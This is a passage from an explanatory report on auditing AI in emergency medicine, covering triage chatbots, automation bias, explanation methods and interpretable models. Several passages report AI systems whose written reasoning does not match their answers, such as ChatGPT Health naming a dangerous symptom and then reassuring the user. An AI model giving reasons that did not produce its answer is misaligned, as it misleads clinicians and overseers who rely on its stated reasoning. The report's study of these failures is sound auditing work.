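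A similar test of psychiatric emergencies, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), records 23 answers in which a chatbot rated an emergency as less than an emergency. The chatbots also had to state their confidence, and it was high in all 23 answers. Because 95.6% of all the confidence ratings were high, a high rating gave a reader almost no information. The study's main measure was the share of emergencies that a chatbot rated too low. A chatbot that called every patient an emergency would score perfectly, so a buyer also needs the over-triage rate.

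Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas tested language models against what later happened to real patients (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). They used records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess to form pairs of patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked each model whom to see first. With neutral summaries, the models chose the patient who later got worse well over half the time. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again.

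The researchers made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the highest figures across the models and hospitals, and results varied widely between models. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

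A history of frequent visits is a fact that might carry some information about risk, so a model that takes it into account is not necessarily repeating a prejudice, even if it is wrong about these particular patients. The researchers' comparison of wordings is better evidence of prejudice. They described the same idea neutrally (an established patient with several chronic conditions) and in stigmatising terms, and the stigmatising version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. A model could therefore move the 74-year-old woman down the queue because a clinician used such a phrase in a note years earlier.

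The study does not show how often this would harm patients in practice, because the models chose between two people in deliberately close cases, while a nurse ranks a whole waiting room. A department has to repeat the test to learn how its own model behaves, since another model's result is a poor guide.

### What language models add to the audit problem

Unlike a sepsis model, which receives the same set of measurements for every patient, a chatbot receives whatever the doctor types. One doctor may write that a patient has been confused since this morning, while another may call her a poor historian, meaning that she cannot give a clear account of her illness. An audit that uses carefully written cases may therefore not predict how the chatbot will respond to hurried notes full of abbreviations.

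Free text also takes more work to score. A hospital can count a sepsis alarm's missed cases with a database query, but someone has to read a chatbot's answers. The two doctors who scored the Boston cases gave the same score to 54% of the 911 lists they assessed. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.51, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When doctors disagree this much about what counts as a good answer, a small difference between two products may only reflect who did the scoring.

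The same question can also produce different answers, because a language model builds its reply piece by piece and most products choose each piece partly at random from the likely candidates. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot once about each of 100 patients and gets 10 wrong answers. The chatbot may always fail on those 10 patients, or it may fail on any patient one time in ten. In the first case, the hospital can look for what the 10 have in common and warn staff. In the second, there is no pattern to find, and asking again would often correct the error. The auditor can tell which is happening by asking about each patient five times.

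This variation makes it harder to detect when a vendor has changed the model. Resubmitting an old case can reveal an update to a sepsis alarm, but one changed answer from a chatbot does not show that the vendor updated the model. A hospital needs about 200 answers from before the change and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%.

An update that improves a model's average accuracy can still make some answers worse. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with the older GPT-4 on 70 difficult published cases. The newer model found the correct or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of them, against 72.9% for GPT-4. It did better on 17 cases, the same on 48 and worse on 5. A doctor who had learned which cases GPT-4 handled well would have been wrong about some of them after the switch, and might not have known that the model had changed.

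Some doctors use chatbots on their personal phones, outside the hospital's systems. The hospital then has no contract with the company and no record of the chatbot's version, the question or the answer. The patient's notes contain only what the doctor decided. Nobody can match the chatbot's answers to outcomes or reliably count how often staff use it. Blocking the websites on hospital computers does not prevent this, but an approved tool that keeps records at least gives staff an alternative that the hospital can audit.

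A language model can write out its reasoning, but this does not solve the black-box problem. The model generates that text in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons produced the answer. According to Becker's Hospital Review, ChatGPT Health sometimes named a dangerous symptom and then reassured the user, so a doctor who read only the reasoning would have expected the opposite advice.

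*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* offers some evidence that a model can register a patient's symptoms without visibly using them to choose an answer. The researchers looked for internal signals that correspond to medical findings in models whose weights are public. These signals were active while the model processed the patient's story but inactive when it chose a letter from A to D. A hospital that uses a closed product cannot make this measurement.

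An auditor can still test the AI's reasoning from the outside by changing one detail in a case at a time. If deleting the words "frequent visitor" moves a patient up the queue, and the written explanation never mentioned her earlier visits, the explanation left out something that affected the answer. The auditor has to run each version several times to check that the difference is not random.

### Right diagnosis, unsafe route

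Most tests of AI diagnosis score the final answer, but the decisions made before it also affect the patient. Suppose a system attributes the 74-year-old woman's fever and confusion to a simple bladder infection and recommends sending her home with tablets. If it correctly diagnoses sepsis the next day, when her blood cultures are positive, a test of final diagnoses would count the case as a success.

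In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an audit to find such cases. They used 300 clinical cases: 96 admissions to a cardiology department in China, 96 emergency admissions to cardiology from MIMIC-IV (a research database of American hospital records), and 108 teaching cases called ASCENT. In each case, they set a checkpoint at admission and another at each later day or stage that brought new results. At each checkpoint, they gave the AI system only its own earlier decisions and the information doctors could have had by then, without the doctors' assessments and plans. The system had to state its likely diagnoses and recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go.

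To score a decision, the researchers split it into parts, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a plan for discharge. They scored each part from 0 to 2 for clinical acceptability and from 0 to 3 for potential harm. The whole decision took the worst score of any part, and necessary actions that the system left out also counted. The researchers called a decision "potentially unsafe" if its potential harm was moderate or severe (2 or 3).

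The table covers only the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| An earlier decision was | Chinese hospital | MIMIC-IV | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially unsafe | 55% (43–67%) | 76% (60–88%) | 40% (26–55%) |
| Clinically unacceptable | 25% (16–37%) | 51% (35–67%) | 24% (19–32%) |

The most common fault was failing to recommend something urgent, a label clinicians assigned to 42% of the faulty parts in the Chinese cases. Someone who checks a log of a system's recommendations only for bad advice will miss these omissions.

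The seven systems ranged from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model much newer than o1. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision. These figures imply that about 59% of all its runs reached an acceptable diagnosis without a potentially unsafe decision. The 35.2% is uncertain because clinicians rated only a sample of the runs, and the estimate for each system assumes that runs with similar automated scores are equally safe whichever system produced them.

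The researchers did not test GPT-5.6 Sol on the American cases because MIMIC-IV's terms prohibit sending its records to public model services. They could test only systems that they ran on their own machines. Chen and colleagues point out that this makes the commercial systems hospitals are most likely to buy the hardest to test on this kind of data.

The rates are high partly because the audit flags a whole run for a single potentially unsafe decision, and a longer stay gives more chances for one. But 40.5% of the correct runs at the Chinese hospital already had one within the first two checkpoints after admission, so length of stay does not fully explain the rates. A larger limitation is that the researchers did not score the treating doctors' decisions by the same rules, so nobody can tell from this study whether the systems were more dangerous than ordinary care.

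The results also apply only loosely to emergency departments. The hospital cases moved forward a day at a time, while an emergency doctor may have only minutes to decide. The MIMIC-IV sample left out everyone who died or needed intensive care, the patients for whom a mistake in the first hour matters most. Admission decisions come closest to emergency work, and 23% of those at the Chinese hospital were potentially unsafe.

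Chen and colleagues then tested how the system responds to objections by stopping runs at the first error and giving it either a bare instruction to reconsider or a correction that explained the problem and the right action. In a sample of 150 errors, the explained correction fixed 74% and the bare instruction 25%, so a doctor who merely rejects a recommendation will usually meet the same error again. But the system made a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decision within two checkpoints after 30% of the explained corrections, compared with 20% of the bare instructions. The researchers suspect that a system may keep following a correction after new results have made that correction outdated.

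### Using a language model as the judge

Scoring thousands of decisions by hand would take doctors a long time, so Chen and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, score them all. But they based their main results on human ratings. Three people from a group of ten with clinical backgrounds independently rated every decision in 300 of the 1,289 runs, and a senior physician settled the widest disagreements. The researchers then weighted these ratings to represent all the runs.

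The automated judge would have been misleading on its own. It flagged 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while the clinicians rated 23.5% unsafe. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.21. These three figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 decisions.

| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 170 | 330 | 500 |
| Judge: not unsafe | 65 | 435 | 500 |
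| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

The judge flags about 72% of unsafe decisions (its sensitivity), and about 34% of the decisions it flags are unsafe (its PPV). A hospital could use it to choose which decisions its doctors should review first, as long as they also check a sample of the decisions it does not flag. The hospital could not use the number of decisions the judge flags as a measure of safety.

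The clinicians are an imperfect standard too. When all ten rated the same 50 errors, they agreed little beyond chance on whether a decision was potentially unsafe (kappa 0.16). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be cases on which doctors would disagree. But random disagreement does not explain why the judge found unsafe decisions twice as often, which suggests that its standard was stricter. All the raters knew the patient's final diagnosis, which can make an earlier omission look more obvious than it was, although they were instructed to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. The three senior physicians also co-wrote the paper. They did not know which system had made a decision or how the judge had scored it, but a hospital that adopts the method would do better to have doctors from outside the project settle disputes.

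## Do staff catch the system's errors, and do explanations help them?

In experiments, clinicians often fail to reject an AI system's wrong outputs and fail to act on its right ones, although most of these experiments used written cases or simulated patients. This matters because hospitals often answer doubts about a black-box system by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision. A hospital could tolerate a system it cannot audit if clinicians reliably rejected its wrong outputs and acted on its right ones.

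### Accepting wrong outputs and ignoring right ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission and omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, for example by sending the 74-year-old woman home because the software suggests a simple bladder infection. A nurse makes an error of omission by not looking into the woman's confusion because no sepsis alarm has gone off.

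Alert fatigue means that staff who have answered many false alarms begin to dismiss alerts without checking them, including correct ones. When seven in eight alerts are false, as with some sepsis alarms, a nurse who dismisses one is usually right. If a hospital makes alerts harder to ignore to reduce these dismissals, staff may accept more wrong alerts. Warning them not to trust the system can reduce that risk, but they may then dismiss more correct alerts.

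Time pressure should worsen both problems, because checking an output takes time. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traced over-reliance in aviation, medicine and the military to limited attention. It found that people were most likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load. People defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

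Suppose a nurse receives 20 alerts in a shift and needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes an hour and, at a PPV of 13%, finds two or three patients with sepsis. A nurse without a spare hour must accept or dismiss some alerts without checking them.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers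 made up the suggestions, so the study measures how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, and a real product might be wrong more or less often.

Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases.

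Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points. The doctors also had more than 12 minutes per case, which is a long time in an emergency department. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

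A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion has not necessarily followed it, since the doctor might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in about half. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of cases where they could see it and 38.8% of cases where they could not.

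The 17-point difference is the better estimate of automation bias, and it was not statistically significant. Overall, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6% of consultations) than without it (62.3%). One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Doctors follow wrong advice from people as well. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate whichever label it had, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). An AI system differs from a mistaken colleague mainly in that it can give the same wrong advice in every room of the department.

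It is unclear how far these results apply to real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a computer classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors did not copy its output wholesale, but their notes would also have been unchanged if they had ignored it. Doctors' own accounts are not much help. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee family doctors in Germany, one participant said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer, but three others recalled cases in which an answer had nearly swayed them.

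### Dispatchers who did not act on correct alerts

The Copenhagen trial, which hid a random half of the cardiac arrest alerts from dispatchers, is the clearest randomised evidence of staff not acting on correct output. Dispatchers who accepted an alert had instructions to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a doctor. Blomberg and colleagues compared the 654 calls in which the model was right.

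| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Average time to the model's alert | 1.4 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests despite an alert on the screen. In the other 296, they recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert, no sooner than dispatchers who had not seen one. The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, because the 2.6-point difference in recognition has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. The alerts could have raised recognition by almost 7 points or lowered it slightly. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised more than 90% of these arrests, so the most they could have improved was less than 10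 points.

Fatigue from too many alerts is an unlikely explanation, because the software showed only about 2,580 in 16 months, or roughly five a day across the whole dispatch centre. But 82% of them were false, so dispatchers had good reason to trust their own impression of a call. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the alerts also came without reasons. Blomberg and colleagues regret not giving the dispatchers more training and recommend making the model more specific, so that a higher share of its alerts are correct.

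The researchers estimated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. A city might reasonably accept that trade-off, but an individual dispatcher cannot make that decision for it in the middle of a call.

A small share of bad outputs may be enough to make users lose trust in a system. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics ignored many beneficial recommendations from a language model that commented on their decisions. They told researchers they had lost confidence in it after it gave responses that did not fit the case.

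### How Shapley values and heat maps work

Vendors and researchers often propose explanations to help staff decide which outputs to trust. For systems that use measurements, a common type of post-hoc explanation divides the score among the inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a sepsis model uses only temperature and breathing rate, and the woman has a fever and fast breathing. The scores below are invented.

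| What the model knows about her | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Fever only | 20 |
| Fast breathing only | 15 |
| Both | 45 |

The software has to explain why her score is 35 points above the starting value of 10. If it adds the fever first, the fever raises the score by 10 points and the breathing then adds 25. If it adds the breathing first, the breathing raises the score by 5 and the fever then adds 30. The Shapley value of each input is its average over the two orders:

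Fever: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20

Fast breathing: (25 + 5) / 2 = 15

The two values add up to 35, so the method accounts for the whole difference. With three inputs there are six orders to average. With 66 inputs, as in version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, there are about 74 billion billion combinations of known and unknown inputs, so software has to use shortcuts.

To treat an input as unknown, the software typically substitutes values from other patients, because a model usually needs a value for every input. The explanation then depends on who those patients are. The software attributes much of the woman's score to her fever if the other patients have normal temperatures, but little if they are on an infectious-disease ward, where most patients also have a fever, even though her score and the model are the same in both cases.

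For images, the explanation is usually a heat map. Grad-CAM, a common method, estimates how strongly the output depends on the features that a neural network has detected in each region, then colours the most influential regions. It requires access to the network's internals, but Shapley values can be estimated from inputs and outputs alone if the vendor allows enough queries.

### When a correct explanation does not help the doctor

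Suppose a man has the same temperature and breathing rate as the woman, but he has influenza and she has sepsis. Both get the same score and the same explanation, because the explanation depends only on the model and its inputs. An explanation can therefore accurately describe how the model produced an alert even when the alert is false.

An explanation is more useful to a doctor who knows something the model does not. If the woman is breathing fast because her hip hurts, the doctor can discount that part of the score, but may discount it by the wrong amount. The explanation attributes 15 points to her breathing, so the doctor might lower her score from 45 to 30. But the model would give a patient with a fever and normal breathing a score of 20. A Shapley value averages an input's effect over the different orders in which the inputs can be added, so it is not the amount the score would fall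 if that input alone were normal.

Other accurate explanations give doctors information they already have or leave out what they need to know. If a sepsis alarm goes off mainly because a doctor has ordered antibiotics, an explanation that lists the antibiotic order first is accurate but doesn't help the doctor who placed it. A heat map can highlight the correct part of a lung without showing whether the network responded to fluid, a rib or a fault in the image.

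### Experiments with explanations

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps help clinicians reject a faulty model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states took part online. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases had no AI, the next six had AI predictions, and the last had advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions.

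Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

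| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two points of the loss from the biased models, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Most of the loss occurred because clinicians accepted diagnoses of conditions the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice maps focused entirely on the wrong parts of the X-ray. The losses from the biased models were also much larger than the gains from the accurate one. Without heat maps, the accurate model's whole benefit would disappear if about one prediction in five came from a model as biased as these.

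An online survey differs from a hospital shift, and these clinicians did not work in emergency departments. They may also not have known how to interpret a heat map. Training might help with that, but even radiologists and surgeons, who regularly read medical images, do not clearly benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map could easily be due to chance.

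Written reasoning has had better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

| Advice | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
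|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors, but their figures do not support this well. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation, though this comparison is uncertain because GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often in this format. An analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning made doctors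 more willing to accept correct diagnoses. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

References to medical literature can also both help and mislead doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed 46 dermatology doctors an AI's answers to multiple-choice questions, along with the sources it cited. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers of their own but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

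The doctors also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer, doctors who saw no support kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, doctors who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it, so the gap does not prove that the sources changed anyone's mind. A study by Umerenkov and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), likewise found that a language model's explanations made doctors agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

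A warning about a particular output may work better than a reason for it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in the advice for three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in earlier tests and a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. But errors that researchers insert into ChatGPT's advice may be easy for other models to spot. If several models learned the same mistake from similar training data, the light would be green even though the advice was wrong.

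### The dispute over explanations

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors cannot use existing explanation methods to decide whether to trust an output for a particular patient, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. That year, Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that an explanation generated after an output may not give the real reasons for it.

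*Beyond Explainability*, a student essay by Hackstadt from Santa Clara University's ethics centre, makes a similar case. It goes too far in objecting that an explanation can never be completely faithful because it would then be identical to the model, since an incomplete summary can still be true and useful. Its stronger objection is that an explanation can make people trust an output more but has no bearing on whether the output is correct. IBM's Watson for Oncology once recommended a chemotherapy drug and cited a study showing that it worked, but doctors used the drug only when cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and this patient's had not.

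Supporters of explanations argue that patients need them to give informed consent. Hackstadt accepts that a doctor who cannot explain a prediction cannot obtain fully informed consent, but considers a misleading explanation worse than none. For many decisions, error rates would be more useful than explanations. A woman offered antibiotics because of an alarm benefits more from knowing how often the alarm is wrong for patients like her than from seeing a list of Shapley values.

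The argument that explanations let people contest a decision is more persuasive. If a patient learns that treatment for opioid addiction raised her overdose score, she can point out that the treatment makes her safer, and the doctor can take that into account. The explanation has to be accurate, or she may dispute an input that hardly mattered. NarxCare's overdose score is a logistic regression, so its vendor could calculate each input's contribution directly from the formula. This is one reason to prefer interpretable models when people may need to challenge the result.

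Even critics such as Hackstadt accept post-hoc explanations for their third use, finding faults. In Jabbour's experiment, each clinician saw only a few heat maps, each next to a plausible prediction. An auditor could look through maps from hundreds of X-rays, notice that they kept highlighting bone, and suspect that the model was using age. The auditor could then confirm the fault by comparing the model's predictions for similar patients just below and just above 80. A misleading map might waste a few hours of an auditor's time, but it may lead a doctor to give a patient the wrong treatment.

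*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends a similar check for systems that use measurements. The auditor sorts past outputs into correct alerts, false alarms, missed cases and correct non-alerts, then compares the most influential inputs in each group. If antibiotic orders are the main influence on correct alerts, the system may be flagging cases that doctors already suspect. According to the checklist, the same inputs may be the most influential in both correct and incorrect predictions, in which case the comparison reveals little.

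The evidence on whether explanations help auditors comes mostly from individual cases, with mixed results. Heat maps led to no firm conclusion in the hip-fracture audit, Panigutti and colleagues got a puzzling explanation, and the Toronto team found its kidney model's fault without using explanations. A direct test would give two groups of auditors the same faulty model, provide explanations to only one group, and count the faults each group finds.

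A hospital that cannot query the model freely may have only the short list of influential factors the vendor chooses to display beside a score, and no way to check whether that list is accurate.

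## Can emergency AI be built so that its decisions can be inspected?

A hospital with an interpretable model does not need a vendor's list of influential factors, because a person can follow the whole path from the inputs to the output. Some developers instead keep a complex model but make the system store every decision for later review. Both designs expose faults that are hard to find from outside, but a hospital still has to test either kind of system on its own patients.

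### From points to curves

CURB-65, the pneumonia score described earlier, is a points score. The doctor adds up a few whole numbers, and the total indicates the risk. The score is simple, but it loses detail because it sorts each measurement into one of only two bands. A patient of 64 gets no point for age, while patients of 65 and 95 get one point each.

A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces the points with curves. For each input, the developer fits a curve showing how much every possible value raises or lowers the risk. The prediction is the sum of these contributions:

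log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is an input such as age, and each f is the curve for that input. The starting value, β₀, reflects how common the outcome is. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1 however many contributions the model adds. Each curve is a straight line in a logistic regression and moves in whole-number steps in a points score.

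Suppose the 74-year-old woman has pneumonia, and about 10% of such patients die, which gives a starting value of −2.2. The curves add 0.1 for her age, 0.6 for her fast breathing, 0.4 for her raised urea and nothing for the other inputs. (These contributions are invented.) The total is −1.1, a risk of 25%. If the doctor knows she is breathing fast because her hip hurts, the doctor can subtract the 0.6 to get −1.7, a risk of 15%. The model would give the same answer if her breathing rate were average, because each input's contribution does not depend on the others. Subtracting a Shapley value instead can give the wrong answer.

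Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers it a major advantage of interpretable models that users can see what a model leaves out and allow for it. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know that they have to allow for that themselves. An emergency doctor given an unexplained score has the same problem with any information the software does not record.

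Rudin also points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% for a five-item score.

Interpretable models have no single definition, as Rudin acknowledges, and some are much easier to read than others. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presents a pneumonia model with 46 curves and 10 heat maps, where each heat map shows the combined effect of two inputs. A doctor could look through these in an afternoon. The paper's model of hospital readmissions has more than 4,000 terms, and nobody could review them all. For any one patient, the software can sort the terms by how much they affect the prediction, and usually fewer than 100 matter.

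### The model that considered asthma protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several American institutions tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They hoped hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Their most accurate models were neural networks, but they also tried a program that learned readable rules from the same kind of records. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

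The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send people with asthma home would have denied them the care that had kept such patients alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma was protective. They knew several ways to correct this but could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive especially careful treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but the researchers could fix that by changing one weight.

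Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their curves to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients, and found the asthma pattern again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which the earlier team had not noticed. They suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get more treatment and get it sooner.

Other curves reflected how hospitals had recorded the data. Patients with no urea result had a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. The first Epic sepsis model similarly picked up doctors' suspicions from antibiotic orders. The data also contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated all such rates as normal, and the database stored them as zero. If another hospital's software sent the model a true heart rate of 80, the model would have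 to use a part of the curve that wasn't based on any patients.

Outside testing could easily have missed the asthma fault. In the old records, patients with asthma did die less often, so a test would count their low risk scores as correct. A silent trial, in which staff don't see the scores, would give the same result because doctors would still send these patients to intensive care. The harm would begin only when staff acted on the scores. An auditor could find the fault by resubmitting a case with asthma added, but would first have to think of asthma, whereas anyone who looked through the 46 curves would come across it.

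Readers will mostly notice patterns that contradict what they already know. The pneumonia model's risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the earlier jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they cannot rule out an artefact of the model. The curves show correlations, and refitting the model with an input added or removed can change the other curves.

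Repairing a curve also takes judgement. A developer can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but cannot work out from the records how much it should rise, because they include few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment. The repaired model may even look less accurate on old records, since it no longer reproduces a pattern found in them.

### How accurate interpretable models are

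Many developers assume that a model has to be complex to be accurate. Caruana and colleagues tested this by training readable and opaque models on the same records. Their second task used data on almost 300,000 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
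| GAM | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs of inputs | Yes, with more effort | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many small models in sequence) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The curves did about as well as the opaque models on both tasks. They scored slightly higher on the pneumonia data, but the test included only about 470 deaths, so each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.02. Straight lines did clearly worse on readmissions. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the measurements in the pneumonia data with bands chosen by medical experts, their best model's AUROC fell by about 0.01, which gives some idea of how much a points score loses by using bands.

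Rudin argues that such results are typical when the inputs are meaningful measurements, as they are in a sepsis or triage score. She also argues that a readable model can end up more accurate, because developers notice errors in the data and correct them. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from finding faults in the data and reprocessing it.

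On another dataset from the 1990s pneumonia project, however, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77, so a hospital that chose the readable model would have ranked patients by risk much less accurately. Curves might have closed the gap, as they did on the data in the table, but Caruana and colleagues did not try them on that dataset.

In newer evidence from emergency care, Wong and colleagues found that version 2 of Epic's sepsis alarm, a long series of decision trees, outperformed version 1, a weighted sum, at all four health systems. Epic also changed the inputs, and each hospital tuned version 2 to its own patients, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement required an opaque model. Epic could test this by fitting a GAM to version 2's inputs and publishing both results.

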